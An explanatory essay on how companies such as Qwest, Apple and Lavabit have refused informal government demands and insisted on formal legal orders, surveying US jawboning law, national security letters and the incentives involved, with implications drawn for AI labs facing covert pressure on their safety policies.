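# Refusing Voluntary Compliance: How Firms Have Forced Governments to Issue Formal Orders, and What This Implies for AI Labs

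## What is the difference between a government request, a threat and a legal order?

A government that wants something from a private company, such as a customer's records, the withdrawal of a book or a change to a product, can ask for it, press for it or order it. Many companies do what officials ask, which is voluntary compliance when no law or order yet requires it. Formal compulsion starts when an authority issues an order under a named legal power. The order binds the company, which can in principle challenge it.

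Since 2001 a handful of firms have refused to comply quietly with government demands. Some held out for an order, and some fought the order when it came. They include the telephone company Qwest, the internet company Yahoo, the small email provider Lavabit, and Apple, in the United States in 2016 and later in Britain. In 2026 the AI lab Anthropic refused terms that the Pentagon wanted. Their experience bears on how other AI labs might respond if a state covertly demands a change to a lab's safety policy, meaning its rules on how its models behave, who may use them for what, and when it may release a model. A lab writes much of that policy itself, so it could often make the change without an order and without outsiders noticing.

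### From polite request to contempt fine

State demands form a rough ladder, from a request that a firm may ignore to a fine for disobeying a judge.

| Kind of demand | Example | Does refusal break the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Polite request | A US cybersecurity agency passes reports of election misinformation to social media platforms and leaves the decision to them | No |
| Threat | A state commission tells a book distributor that the attorney general will act if he does not comply | No |
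| Contract condition | The Pentagon wants its contract with Anthropic to allow uses that the lab rules out (2026) | No, though breaking a term already signed is a breach of contract |
| Agency order without a judge | The FBI sends a telephone company a national security letter demanding customer records | Yes, unless a court sets the letter aside |
| Court order | A judge orders Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone (2016) | Yes, unless a court lifts the order |
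| Contempt fine | A judge fines Lavabit $5,000 a day until it hands over its encryption keys (2013) | The fine is the penalty for having refused |

The polite request comes from the record in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a Supreme Court case about federal pressure on social media platforms. The agency making the request typically added that it would take no action, favourable or unfavourable, whatever the platforms decided. The threat comes from *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), a Supreme Court case about a campaign against indecent books.

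The main legal divide is between a contract condition and an agency order. A firm can refuse a request, a threat or a contract condition without breaking the law, though it may lose business or make enemies. A firm that refuses a legal order is disobeying the law unless a court takes its side. An order can be binding even if no judge has approved it. For example, a national security letter binds the firm that receives it, although the FBI has to go to court to enforce it.

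A request is harder to tell from a threat than from an order. In 2021 White House officials sent Facebook detailed questions about vaccine misinformation and sometimes recommended changes to its policies. One official, annoyed at the answers, wrote that "we have been considering our options on what to do about it". In public, White House spokespeople raised the possibility of changes to antitrust law and to Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. None of these messages was an order, and Facebook had to judge for itself how threatening they were.

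### Formal does not mean public

A government can make a demand publicly or privately whether or not the demand is a formal order, and the main cases include all four combinations.

| | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Court order to Apple over the iPhone (2016); supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic (2026) | Surveillance directives to Yahoo (from 2007); court orders to Lavabit (2013); national security letters; British notice to Apple (2025) |
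| Informal | Pentagon pressure on Anthropic over contract terms (2026); a regulator's remarks about the broadcaster ABC (2025) | Request to Qwest for customers' call records (2001); a New York regulator's meeting with the insurance market Lloyd's (2018) |

The law can require formal orders to be kept secret. A national security letter usually comes with a gag order, which legally bars the recipient from revealing the demand or its contents. The British order to Apple was a technical capability notice, which requires a firm to keep or build the ability to give the authorities access to data. These notices are also secret by law.

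Informal threats can be made in public. When Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, criticised the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel, he also said the commission could act against ABC, which produces the show. ABC had received no order that it could appeal, but critics thought this was unlawful coercion, according to the National Constitution Center's *How the Supreme Court ruled on press censorship cases*.

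The combination of informal and secret leaves the least trace. There is no document to challenge, and usually no gag order either, so the secret lasts only as long as both sides keep it. (Classified information is an exception, since revealing it can be a crime.)

The table classifies each demand as it began, and several have since changed. The British notice to Apple, for example, leaked within weeks. The supply-chain risk designation, a finding that excludes a supplier from certain federal procurement, does not fit neatly into the categories. It is a formal act that a court can review, but it does not order the supplier to do anything. It works as a sanction on a firm that has already refused.

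### Where US law separates persuasion from coercion

Jawboning is the usual name for informal government pressure on a firm, whether by request, warning or threat, without a binding order. Some writers use the word only for coercive pressure, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Welcomes Supreme Court Decision in NRA v. Vullo* does. Under US law, officials may criticise a firm and argue with it as forcefully as they like, but they may not coerce it into suppressing speech that the First Amendment bars them from suppressing themselves.

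The principle goes back to *Bantam Books*. Rhode Island had set up a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which sent distributors lists of books and magazines that it found "objectionable" for readers under 18. Max Silverstein & Sons, the wholesaler for four New York paperback publishers in most of the state, received at least 35 such notices. The commission thanked Silverstein in advance for his cooperation and usually reminded him of its duty to recommend prosecutions. The first notice read, "The Attorney General will act for us in case of non-compliance." A police officer usually visited soon after a notice arrived to ask what he had done. Silverstein stopped filling orders for the listed titles, including *Peyton Place*, and sent his staff to collect unsold copies from the shops.

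The commission had no power to punish anyone, and the state argued that the commission only gave legal advice. The Court accepted that Silverstein was "free" to ignore the notices, in that refusing would have broken no law. But it held that his compliance was not voluntary, because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. A firm that gives in to a threat can therefore be complying involuntarily in the constitutional sense even though no order requires it to comply.

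The publishers sued, but Silverstein did not. The justices found this unsurprising, reasoning that a distributor who loses a few titles has too little at stake to go to court.

The leading modern case, *NRA v. Vullo* (FindLaw, 2024), has the same structure. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, sued Maria Vullo, who had run the New York department that regulates insurers and banks. Vullo had been investigating insurance that the NRA offered its members, some of which did break state law. According to the NRA, she met privately with Lloyd's executives in February 2018, two weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. The NRA alleged that she described a range of technical violations in the market that were unrelated to the NRA, and said her department would be "less interested in pursuing" them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent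 insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review their ties with the NRA. In May Lloyd's publicly cut its ties with the group. Lloyd's later paid a $5 million fine, and two other firms in the NRA's insurance programme paid $7 million and $1.3 million.

A federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, had found the letters even-handed in tone and the meeting an ordinary piece of enforcement. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the lower court had looked at each episode in isolation. The test is whether the official's conduct, viewed in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts commonly look at four things:

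- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient
- whether the recipient perceived a threat
- whether the message refers to adverse consequences

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the opinion, called such considerations "helpful guideposts", and no single one is decisive. An offer to overlook violations in exchange for compliance can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute. It did not help Vullo that some of the NRA's insurance was illegal. Techdirt's *Unanimous SCOTUS To States* quotes Sotomayor's point that the ballot box is "an especially poor check" when an official makes threats in a private meeting.

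Courts have found it hard to say where the line between persuasion and coercion falls, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. The doctrine is also narrow. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in a separate opinion in *Vullo* that coercing a third party does not in itself violate the First Amendment, since governments coerce people lawfully whenever they enforce a statute. A plaintiff must still show that the coercion injured speech. An official who pressures a telephone company for call records may be breaking surveillance law, but *Bantam Books* gives the company little help. An AI lab that wanted to rely on these cases would first have to show that pressure on its safety policy was pressure on speech.

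The NRA lost its case even though the Supreme Court had sided with it on the principle. The Court had ruled at an early stage, taking the NRA's allegations as true, and sent the case back to the appeals court. On 17 July 2025 (the date given in ABA Banking Journal's *Second Circuit dismisses NRA's free speech lawsuit against New York official*, 2025), the appeals court found that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless the law they broke was already clear. Insurance Business' *NRA loses First Amendment appeal as court shields NY regulator* explains the judges' reasoning that earlier rulings had dealt with pressure on publishing and other expressive activity, and none had clearly covered pressure over something like underwriting. The Supreme Court declined to take the case again on 23 February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of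 America v. Vullo*.

The Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri* four weeks after *Vullo*. Two states and five social media users had sued dozens of federal officials and agencies for pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court threw out an injunction against the government, six votes to three, without deciding whether the government had coerced the platforms. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had not shown an injury that was traceable to the officials and that a court order would remedy. Each plaintiff needed evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed the plaintiff's posts, and that this was likely to happen again. The platforms also had their own reasons for removing posts. Facebook, for instance, announced stricter COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before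 White House officials began contacting it.

Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concluded that informal pressure may now be practically impossible to challenge unless the platforms themselves sue. That seems right for most cases, since the firm and the agency hold the evidence that outsiders need. But 2026 brought two partial exceptions. In March the government settled the *Murthy* litigation with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. According to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, it permanently bars the Surgeon General and two agencies from coercing platforms to remove content. In a separate case the government agreed to permanently stop its efforts against a Facebook group and an app that reported the activity of immigration agents, according to FIRE's *Federal officials agree to end censorship of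 Facebook group and app*. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, represented their two creators. These agreements bind the parties but set no precedent for other courts. The JAWBONE Act, a bill that Senators Ron Wyden and Ted Cruz introduced in June 2026, is meant to prevent government suppression of speech, for which victims now have few remedies, according to Techdirt's *Jawboning*.

### The strategy in four steps

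A firm that refuses voluntary compliance does roughly the following.

1. It declines to act merely because an official has asked. It can go on talking to the official, and can still do whatever it would have done under its own rules. Some platforms did a mild version of this in 2021, when they told the White House that posts it had flagged did not violate company policy.
2. It asks for the legal basis in writing: which statute, which authority, what exactly the firm must do. An official who has the power can then use it. One who lacks it, as Rhode Island's commission did, has nothing to cite. The exchange also produces the kind of record that the plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not assemble.
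3. If a valid order arrives, the firm obeys it or contests it, by asking a court to narrow it, suspend it or set it aside.
4. It discloses what the law permits. That may be the whole order, or only the fact that one exists, and under a gag order it may be nothing.

Refusing voluntary compliance is very different from defying a valid order. The firm accepts that the state may compel it, but insists that the state actually do so. If the firm's lawyers are convinced that an order is unlawful, the firm can challenge it, but the order generally remains binding until a court suspends it or sets it aside. A firm that loses its challenge and still refuses is in contempt. Refusing voluntary compliance is therefore weak protection against a bad law. If a statute authorises the demand, the firm ends up doing what the officials wanted, though the demand is better documented.

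Asking for the legal basis also works less well when the demand is a contract condition. An agency acting as a customer needs no special legal power to ask for different terms or to take its business elsewhere, so it may reply that it needs no legal basis. The firm can still insist that the agency use only a customer's remedies, and that any penalty beyond the loss of the contract rest on a named legal power that a court can examine.

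## Why would a firm prefer to be ordered rather than asked?

A firm that waits for an order pays lawyers, irritates officials who may also be its customers or regulators, and may well end up doing what they wanted anyway. But complying under an order has different consequences for both the firm and the officials than complying voluntarily.

### What changes when an order arrives

An order moves responsibility for the decision to the state. If customers find out that a firm handed over their records because an official asked, the firm must explain its choice, but if it was ordered to, it can reply that the law required it. Firms that appear to cooperate voluntarily can lose business. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents that linked major technology companies to the agency's surveillance. US companies lost foreign customers, and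 predictions of the total damage ran from $35 billion to $180 billion, according to *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. But an order shifts the blame only if the public knows about it. Some news outlets wrongly reported that Google and Facebook had willingly given intelligence agencies direct access to their users' data, and technology companies had to sue for permission to publish even the number of secret surveillance orders they received.

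A formal order also gives the firm legal protection. US statutes restrict what communications companies may give the government. The Stored Communications Act, for example, generally bars them from disclosing the content of messages without a valid legal request, so a firm that complies with an informal request may be breaking the law. In 2008, Congress gave retroactive immunity to AT&T and other companies that had helped with NSA surveillance that had no clear legal basis. A firm that cooperates informally today can't be sure Congress would do so again.

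An order creates a document that the firm, a court or a congressional committee can consult years later. It also gives a judge something to review. Customers would face the standing problem that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, but the company knows about the demand, has standing to contest it and can pay for lawyers.

Finally, somebody in the government has to decide whether to issue the order. An official can make a telephone call on a hunch, but an order needs a statute that covers the demand and a lawyer prepared to defend it. Officials probably drop some demands at this stage. That may be the largest effect of refusing voluntary compliance, and it is the hardest to measure because dropped demands leave little trace. The effect does not depend entirely on publicity. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks (2019) argued in *Secret Reason-Giving* that having to give reasons constrains officials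 and improves their decisions even when the reasons stay classified.

### Companies as a check on the state

Legal scholars have mostly worked out this theory for surveillance. Rozenshtein (2018), in *Surveillance Intermediaries*, used that term for companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook, which dominate digital communications and on whose cooperation government surveillance relies. They have financial and ideological reasons to resist requests for user data, and he identified three ways in which they do it:

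- **Proceduralism and litigiousness:** they reject voluntary cooperation, do the minimum that the law requires and go to court aggressively.
- **Technological unilateralism:** they design products that make surveillance harder.
- **Policy mobilisation:** they rally legislators and the public against surveillance.

The first of these is refusing voluntary compliance. On Rozenshtein's account, its main effect is to give other parts of government more control over the agencies that conduct surveillance. When a company insists on legal process, Congress and the courts gain this control, as do parts of the executive with other priorities, such as the departments responsible for trade and foreign relations.

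Deeks (2020), in *Secrecy Surrogates*, extended the idea to classified operations generally. The public cannot see these operations, so it relies on congressional committees, courts and leakers to check them. Committees often lack the incentive, judges defer to the executive on security, and leakers usually break the law. Technology companies can provide some of the missing oversight because the government needs their help and many of them know the subject as well as the officials do. One of her examples concerns Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer, after US regulators had restricted its purchases of American technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, recounted that officials would often tell the company, "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us", and that Microsoft answered, "Great, show us what you know so we can decide for ourselves." Five Republican senators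 wrote to Smith defending the policy but conceded that the FBI or the intelligence agencies could share more of their evidence with affected businesses.

Deeks also listed reasons why companies might not do this job well. A company that questions the intelligence agencies may stop getting early warnings of cyberattacks, and some of its security staff may have come from those agencies and trust their old colleagues too much.

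Jon Michaels's *All the President's Spies* (2008) examined how informal intelligence partnerships between companies and agencies hinder oversight by Congress and the courts. The best-known precedent is Operation Shamrock, under which Western Union gave US intelligence agencies copies of international cables during the Second World War. The arrangement rested on an informal agreement and continued for some thirty years after the war without any legal basis, until a Senate committee exposed it in the 1970s. His *Deputizing Homeland Security* (2010) explains why the state likes such arrangements. Private companies can sometimes collect and share information under fewer legal restrictions than the government, so an agency that obtains data through a willing company may avoid limits that would bind it if it acted alone, which it cannot do this way if the company insists on an order.

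The literature on jawboning reaches similar conclusions about speech. In *Against Jawboning*, Bambauer found that US officials often use threats "at the edge of or outside their authority" to regulate online content, and that internet companies are structurally vulnerable to them. He considered the practice illegitimate and discussed four remedies: legal limits, damage to the reputation of officials who do it, transparency, and publicly labelling it as wrong. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Jawboning against Speech* (2022) that pressure on the right middlemen can achieve nearly anything that legislation can, and many things it cannot.

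After the Supreme Court's 2024 rulings, *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper* (Bambauer, 2024) proposed that courts ask about the threat an official made, the official's authority to justify it, and the official's power to carry it out. A firm that asks for an order tests the official's authority but learns little about their power, which may be considerable even when the authority is missing.

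### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the incentives. Suppose a demand is worth 10 to the state. If the firm complies quietly, the state gets 10 and spends almost nothing. If the firm insists on an order, the state has to spend 4 on legal process, and a court will uphold the demand with probability 0.6. If the demand also becomes public, officials suffer embarrassment or political trouble equivalent to a loss of 3. The state suffers these losses whether or not the court upholds the demand.

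A formal demand made in public is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 4 − 3 = −1 to the state, so sensible officials drop it. The same formal demand made in secret is worth 6 − 4 = 2, so they proceed. The table also includes a demand worth 30 and the case where a rival firm complies quietly, which reduces the state's payoff by a further 1.

| Route | Demand worth 10 | Demand worth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The firm complies quietly | 10 | 30 |
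| Formal order, in public | 6 − 7 = −1 | 18 − 7 = 11 |
| Formal order, in secret | 6 − 4 = 2 | 18 − 4 = 14 |
| A rival complies quietly | 10 − 1 = 9 | 30 − 1 = 29 |

Insisting on an order filters out the state's less valuable demands. With these numbers, the state gains from seeking a public order only if the demand is worth more than 7 / 0.6, or about 11.7, and from seeking a secret order only if it is worth more than 4 / 0.6, or about 6.7. Demands between those two values go ahead only if the state can keep them secret, which is why the gag order matters so much in the cases where a firm did get an order.

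The official's loss from publicity is the least certain number. An official with a popular demand might lose nothing, and then the demand worth 10 would still have a value of 2 when made in public, so it would go ahead. The filter therefore tends to stop demands that officials would find awkward to defend, which will include both abuses and lawful, sensible measures that are unpopular.

The last row of the table is the most discouraging for a firm considering refusal. If a rival will comply, the state loses 1 from the refusal and gets what it demanded from the rival, with no order, judge or record. Deeks wrote that companies can check the executive only as long as it needs their cooperation. Commercial data brokers can serve as the substitute. The US Department of Homeland Security got location data from phone apps through a company called Venntel, according to a review by the American Enterprise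 Institute, a think tank, of a book by the journalist Byron Tau. The contracts for a related product, Locate X, prohibited any mention of its data in court records.

Refusal has more force when the firm is hard to replace. If the rival's product were so much worse that using it lowered the state's payoff by 9, turning to the rival would be worth 1, and officials would do better with a secret order. Refusal also has more force when the rivals refuse too. If every capable supplier insists on a public order, the state's payoff returns to −1.

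### When retaliation makes refusal too expensive

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that quiet compliance has a one-in-four chance of becoming public, and that exposure would cost the firm 20 in lost customers and lawsuits. Quiet compliance then costs the firm 5 on average. Refusing costs it 1 in legal fees, plus the cost of any punishment by the state.

If the state drops the demand when the firm refuses, refusing is cheaper as long as the expected retaliation is below 4. A state that can inflict damage of 10 would have to retaliate at least 40 per cent of the time to remove that advantage. The firm gains less from refusing if the state goes to court, as it would with the demand worth 30. Suppose obeying a public order costs the firm 5, because customers mostly blame the government. The order stands with probability 0.6, so the firm expects to lose 3 from the order and 1 in fees, and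 refusing is cheaper only if expected retaliation is below 1. A 10 per cent chance of damage of 10 is enough to remove the advantage.

Refusal therefore stops being worthwhile soonest when the state badly wants something and can do the firm serious harm. If the government can do damage of 200, because it is the firm's largest customer or can drive other customers away, even a 2 per cent chance of retaliation offsets the whole gain from a dropped demand. The threat is also easy to make, because the state never has to carry it out if the firm gives in. Actually punishing the firm is harder, especially if a court can review the punishment and the dispute becomes public.

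Constitutional law offers some protection when the pressure concerns speech. Lakier (2026), in the University of Chicago Law Review, argued that under the *Vullo* ruling official pressure can be unconstitutional even if the firm could reasonably have resisted it. A response on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, partly accepted this but suggested that courts might still care how much pressure the firm could bear.

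Reid (2026), in *Jawbreaking and Counterboning*, used the dispute over Jimmy Kimmel's talk show to argue that companies that carry speech should have a legal duty to refuse unlawful demands. A broadcaster that gave in to a threat would risk a later penalty, such as losing its licence, at least as serious as the retaliation it had feared. In the example, adding an expected penalty of 7 for quiet compliance would raise its cost from 5 to 12, and refusal would then be the better choice if the expected retaliation were 11 or less. Reid doubted that Congress would pass such a reform, so he proposed that officials warn companies now of future consequences under existing statutes. However, the power to punish firms for giving in would give regulators another threat to use against them.

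### Should a company get to decide?

A chief executive cannot claim a mandate as an elected government can, so if a company's managers can slow down or block what the government wants, their private opinions may override public policy. The scholars who first described companies as a check on government shared this concern. Rozenshtein, quoted in *Cooperation or Resistance?*, warned that "we shouldn't rely on surveillance intermediaries to cure any democratic deficits", partly because their managers often have idiosyncratic views about surveillance. Deeks pointed out that companies owe the public no democratic or contractual duty. In *Facebook Unbound?* (2019), she compared the difficulty of constraining technology companies with that of constraining the security agencies themselves.

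The reply is that insisting on an order leaves the decision to the legislature that wrote the statute and the court that interprets it, which have a better claim to make it. A manager who quietly agrees to an official's request is making public policy too, with even less scrutiny. Companies that insist on process also do not obstruct most requests. Facebook, Google and Twitter each produced at least some data in response to about 80 per cent of US requests in the first half of 2017.

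This reply works well for legal demands and less well for contracts. A firm that refuses a contract because it dislikes the government's intended use is acting on its own view of policy, and no court will settle whether that view is right. Deeks thought companies should check whether the government is acting lawfully and competently and can justify itself, but she was sceptical of letting them check its policy choices. Rozenshtein thought companies undermine democratic control when they redesign their products so that the government cannot use powers it lawfully has. Asking for an order leaves those powers intact.

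A second objection concerns secrecy. Police cannot wiretap a suspect who knows about the wiretap, and an intelligence agency may have good reasons to hide what it can do. *Secret Law* (2018), a Georgetown Law Journal article, treats secret legal rules as a grave threat to democratic accountability, but one that serves practical security purposes, and finds some examples odious and others essentially benign. But a firm can insist on an order without asking for it to be made public. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) observes that government secrets differ in how many people know that they exist. An order seen only by a judge, some government lawyers and the company's counsel is still secret, but more people can object to it than to a private telephone call.

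This concession hurts the firm in the worked example, because the demand worth 10, which fails in public, succeeds in secret. The firm can limit the damage by challenging the secrecy separately. In 2016 Microsoft sued the US government over its routine use of secrecy orders, which were often indefinite and stopped the company from telling customers that it had handed over their data. The Justice Department issued stricter guidelines in October 2017, and Microsoft dropped the case.

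Delay is a more serious problem when lives are at stake. Data from technology companies has been indispensable in terrorism and murder cases, and its value can fall quickly. A demand worth 30 on Monday might be worth 10 by the time a judge rules. Officials who expected this would not go to court, because the public order would be worth −1 to them. They would then go without something that was worth 30 when they asked for it.

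Firms prefer orders in large part because they are prepared to handle them. Large companies have staff who deal with legal requests all day and speed up the urgent ones. Fang (2024), in the Virginia Law Review, cited company figures showing that in 2022 Meta received 125,877 requests backed by legal process in the United States and Google received 107,306. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose data voluntarily in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, so a firm can make an exception for such emergencies and still refuse everything else. Unusual demands are harder to handle because firms have no procedure ready and officials can describe almost anything as urgent.

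Firms that refuse are also suspected of doing it for marketing. In January 2006 Google refused to comply with a US government subpoena for the search queries of millions of users, days before it launched a censored search engine in China. Commentators suggested that it wanted to improve its reputation for privacy at a convenient moment. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL had complied with similar subpoenas without objecting. *Beware of Giant Tech Companies Bearing Jurisprudential Gifts* (2021), a response in the Harvard Law Review Forum, warns that "Giant tech companies are not our advocates."

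Google's motives were probably mixed, but the government still got only some of the records it asked for. Deeks argued more generally that a company can push officials to obey the law without being public-spirited itself. Motive matters more for predicting what the company will do next. A firm that resists because its customers want it to may cooperate when the public mood changes, or when a demand concerns something its customers do not care about. Western Union's arrangement with the intelligence agencies ended abruptly when the Senate committee exposed it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the company resumed working with the government, again informally.

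## What happened to firms that insisted on legal process, and to firms that did not?

After the attacks of September 2001, the government approached telephone companies as well as Western Union. The NSA wanted records showing which Americans had called whom, when and for how long. In May 2006 USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had supplied such records and that Qwest, which ran the local telephone network in 14 mostly western states, had refused.

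### Qwest and the call records

According to the newspaper, Qwest's lawyers asked the NSA to take its proposal to the FISA court, the US court that rules in secret on foreign intelligence surveillance. The agency declined, and also declined to get a letter of authorisation from the attorney general's office. CBS News reported a similar account from Herbert Stern, the lawyer for Qwest's former chief executive Joseph Nacchio. Stern said that the government had neither a warrant nor the FISA court's approval, and that Qwest refused because it had decided that the request violated privacy law.

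Qwest's refusal resembles the case in the worked example where a rival complies. The NSA went without one regional network's records and continued its programme. The public also learned nothing from the refusal at the time, because the programme was classified, and outsiders found out about it more than four years later.

The FISA court first approved the bulk collection of call records in May 2006, the month of the newspaper report. A draft report by the NSA's inspector general, which Snowden leaked in 2013, attributed the change to a carrier that preferred to have a court compel it. That carrier had more leverage than Qwest, which had never joined the programme, because the NSA would have lost records it had been receiving for years.

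Nacchio later claimed that the NSA had denied Qwest a contract in retaliation for its refusal. In court papers unsealed in October 2007, he dated the agency's request to February 2001, almost seven months before the September 11 attacks, according to ABA Journal's *US Had Spy Program Before Sept. 11, Ex-CEO Says*. He had gone to the NSA's headquarters with James Payne, who ran Qwest's government business, to discuss Groundbreaker, a contract to modernise the agency's computer systems. Payne recalled that Nacchio called the request a legal issue, would not overrule his general counsel, and suggested that he might agree if the agency found a lawful way to do it. In July 2001 the NSA gave Groundbreaker to a consortium called the Eagle Alliance. Heavy redactions make it hard to tell whether the February request was the same as the one after the attacks.

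Nacchio's criminal case makes the allegation hard to assess. In April 2007 a jury convicted him on 19 counts of insider trading. Prosecutors said he sold $52 million of stock in 2001 when he knew, but investors did not, that Qwest was having trouble meeting its financial targets. Nacchio answered that his public optimism was sincere because he expected lucrative secret contracts. Retaliation would explain why the contracts never came, so he had a strong motive to allege it whether or not it happened.

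The jury never heard the allegation of retaliation. The judge ruled that Nacchio could tell jurors he had gone to the meeting to discuss Groundbreaker and left it optimistic about revenue, but barred testimony about what else happened there, according to filings quoted in ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO*. Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio’s trial, defense and conviction* explains that his lawyers kept him off the witness stand because they thought cross-examination too risky and he could not have described the alleged retaliation anyway. Former Qwest executives testified that his forecasts did not match the company's internal worries.

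Prosecutors also produced a document that weakens Nacchio's claim of retaliation. It listed Qwest among more than a dozen "strategic vendors" to the Eagle Alliance, according to press coverage that the blog emptywheel (2007) discussed. If the NSA was punishing Qwest, the punishment was incomplete, though a supplier to the winning consortium may earn much less than Nacchio had hoped for. His conviction does not establish the NSA's motives, because the jury decided only what he knew when he sold his shares. When he left custody in September 2013, he said the Snowden leaks had vindicated him. The leaks confirmed that the NSA collected Americans' call records but did not show why Qwest lost the contract.

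### The carriers and their immunity

Two other carriers, Verizon and BellSouth, denied supplying call records to the NSA, and USA Today later conceded that it could not establish that they had contracted to do so. The evidence against AT&T was stronger. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, produced documents about a locked room in San Francisco where the company copied internet traffic for the agency. In January 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in *Hepting v. AT&T*.

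The government joined the case and argued that the lawsuit could not go ahead without exposing state secrets. Judge Vaughn Walker rejected that argument in 2006, and the government and AT&T appealed. In July 2008, before the appeals court ruled, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which contained the retroactive immunity. The Ninth Circuit then sent the case back in a two-sentence order, *Hepting v. AT&T Corporation* (2008).

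The attorney general could end a lawsuit by certifying to the court that the company had received a written request stating that the president had authorised the activity and that officials had found it lawful. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2008), which helped to bring the litigation, complained that the attorney general "need only tell the court" about the request and the legal assurances. The attorney general could also end a suit by certifying that the company had given no help, so a dismissal did not reveal whether a company had cooperated.

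Walker dismissed dozens of suits on immunity grounds in June 2009, EFF reported. The Ninth Circuit upheld the immunity in December 2011, partly because customers could still sue the government. In October 2012 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which ended 33 lawsuits, according to eWeek.

The carriers that cooperated went through more than six years of litigation and bad publicity but paid no damages. Qwest stayed out of the litigation over the programme, but it may have lost government work. Cooperation may have cost less money, though only because Congress changed the law afterwards. Qwest had reportedly asked for a letter from the attorney general's office, similar to the document on which the immunity later depended. Even a firm that means to cooperate has good reason to get the request in writing.

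### Challenges to national security letters

Unlike Qwest, recipients of national security letters faced a demand that the FBI had statutory authority to make. They had to challenge an existing order, usually while under a gag order.

Nicholas Merrill ran Calyx, a small internet provider in New York. In February 2004 an FBI agent delivered a letter demanding records about one of his customers. Merrill did not hand them over, and in April he sued with the ACLU's help, under the name John Doe because a gag kept his identity secret. A judge found the statute behind the letter unconstitutional that September. The FBI withdrew its demand in November 2006 but kept the gag. Merrill could not identify himself as the recipient until a settlement in August 2010, and he could not publish the full letter until November 2015.

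When Merrill could finally publish the letter, it showed that the FBI had interpreted its powers to cover a customer's web browsing history, online purchase records and mobile phone location data, all without a judge's approval. Congress had debated and amended the law several times while he could not show anyone the list.

In July 2005 the FBI sent a letter to Library Connection, a consortium that ran computer systems for Connecticut libraries, demanding to know who had used a particular internet address during 45 minutes of one afternoon that February. Four librarians who led the organisation refused and sued in August. In September a judge ruled against the gag that barred them from discussing the letter, but it stayed in force during the government's appeal, even after the New York Times worked out the consortium's name from badly redacted court papers. The government gave up the appeal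 in April 2006, a month after President George W. Bush signed a renewal of the Patriot Act, the law that had expanded the FBI's power to send these letters. The librarians spoke publicly in May, too late to take part in the debate over the renewal. In June the FBI dropped its demand for the information.

Officials said they had by then ruled out the suspected threat by other means. So a demand can lapse because investigators no longer need what they asked for, and the delay would have mattered more if the threat had been real.

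The Internet Archive, a digital library in San Francisco, got a faster result. In November 2007 it received a letter seeking information about one of its users, and it sued the following month, arguing among other things that the law protected libraries from such demands. The FBI withdrew the letter in April 2008, and the gag ended in May after a little over five months.

The Archive received another letter in 2016. It wrongly told recipients that they could challenge the gag only once a year, a limit Congress had removed in 2015. The Archive's lawyers pointed out the mistake and said that the Archive did not have the records. The FBI withdrew the letter, allowed the Archive to publish it with redactions, and agreed to correct the notice for the many other firms that had received it.

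Large companies have had mixed results challenging national security letters. In 2013, Microsoft challenged one about a business customer, and the FBI withdrew it. Google challenged 19 the same year. A federal judge in San Francisco ordered it to comply with 17 and asked for more information about the other two.

### Subpoenas to unmask critics of immigration enforcement

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has recently used a comparable power, the administrative subpoena, against people who criticise Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. An agency can issue these demands for records without a judge. Unlike most national security letters, they usually come without a gag order. A company that ignores one faces no penalty until a court orders it to comply.

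In September 2025 the operators of StopICE.Net, an alert service with more than 500,000 subscribers, learned that DHS had subpoenaed Meta for data about its Instagram account. They challenged the subpoena immediately, and by early October it was on hold until a judge could hear the case, according to Fortune (2025). ACLU affiliates helped other users fight similar subpoenas in Northern California and Pennsylvania, and in both places DHS withdrew its demand before a judge could rule. The Pennsylvania dispute concerned Montco Community Watch, which posted sightings of immigration agents in Montgomery County. DHS had relied on a customs law meant for inspecting importers' records, and it withdrew in January 2026.

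In these cases only the users went to court. The companies warned them and waited. Technology firms often but not always notify users of such subpoenas, according to the ACLU's *When the Government Demands Info About Your Online Accounts* (2026), and a user who isn't notified cannot object. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Google, Meta and Reddit had complied with some of the subpoenas. US Representative Robin Kelly and other members of Congress wrote to technology companies to ask whether they had ever challenged or narrowed one.

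The ACLU says DHS has sent hundreds of these subpoenas in the past year, so a few withdrawals did little to stop the programme. After users and companies pushed back, the government moved to grand jury subpoenas, according to the ACLU's account in ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026). Prosecutors issue these on behalf of a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides in secret whether to bring criminal charges. The ACLU counts dozens of them, sent to companies including Meta, Bluesky and X, and calls the investigation a "bad-faith fishing expedition". Four anonymous users have sued.

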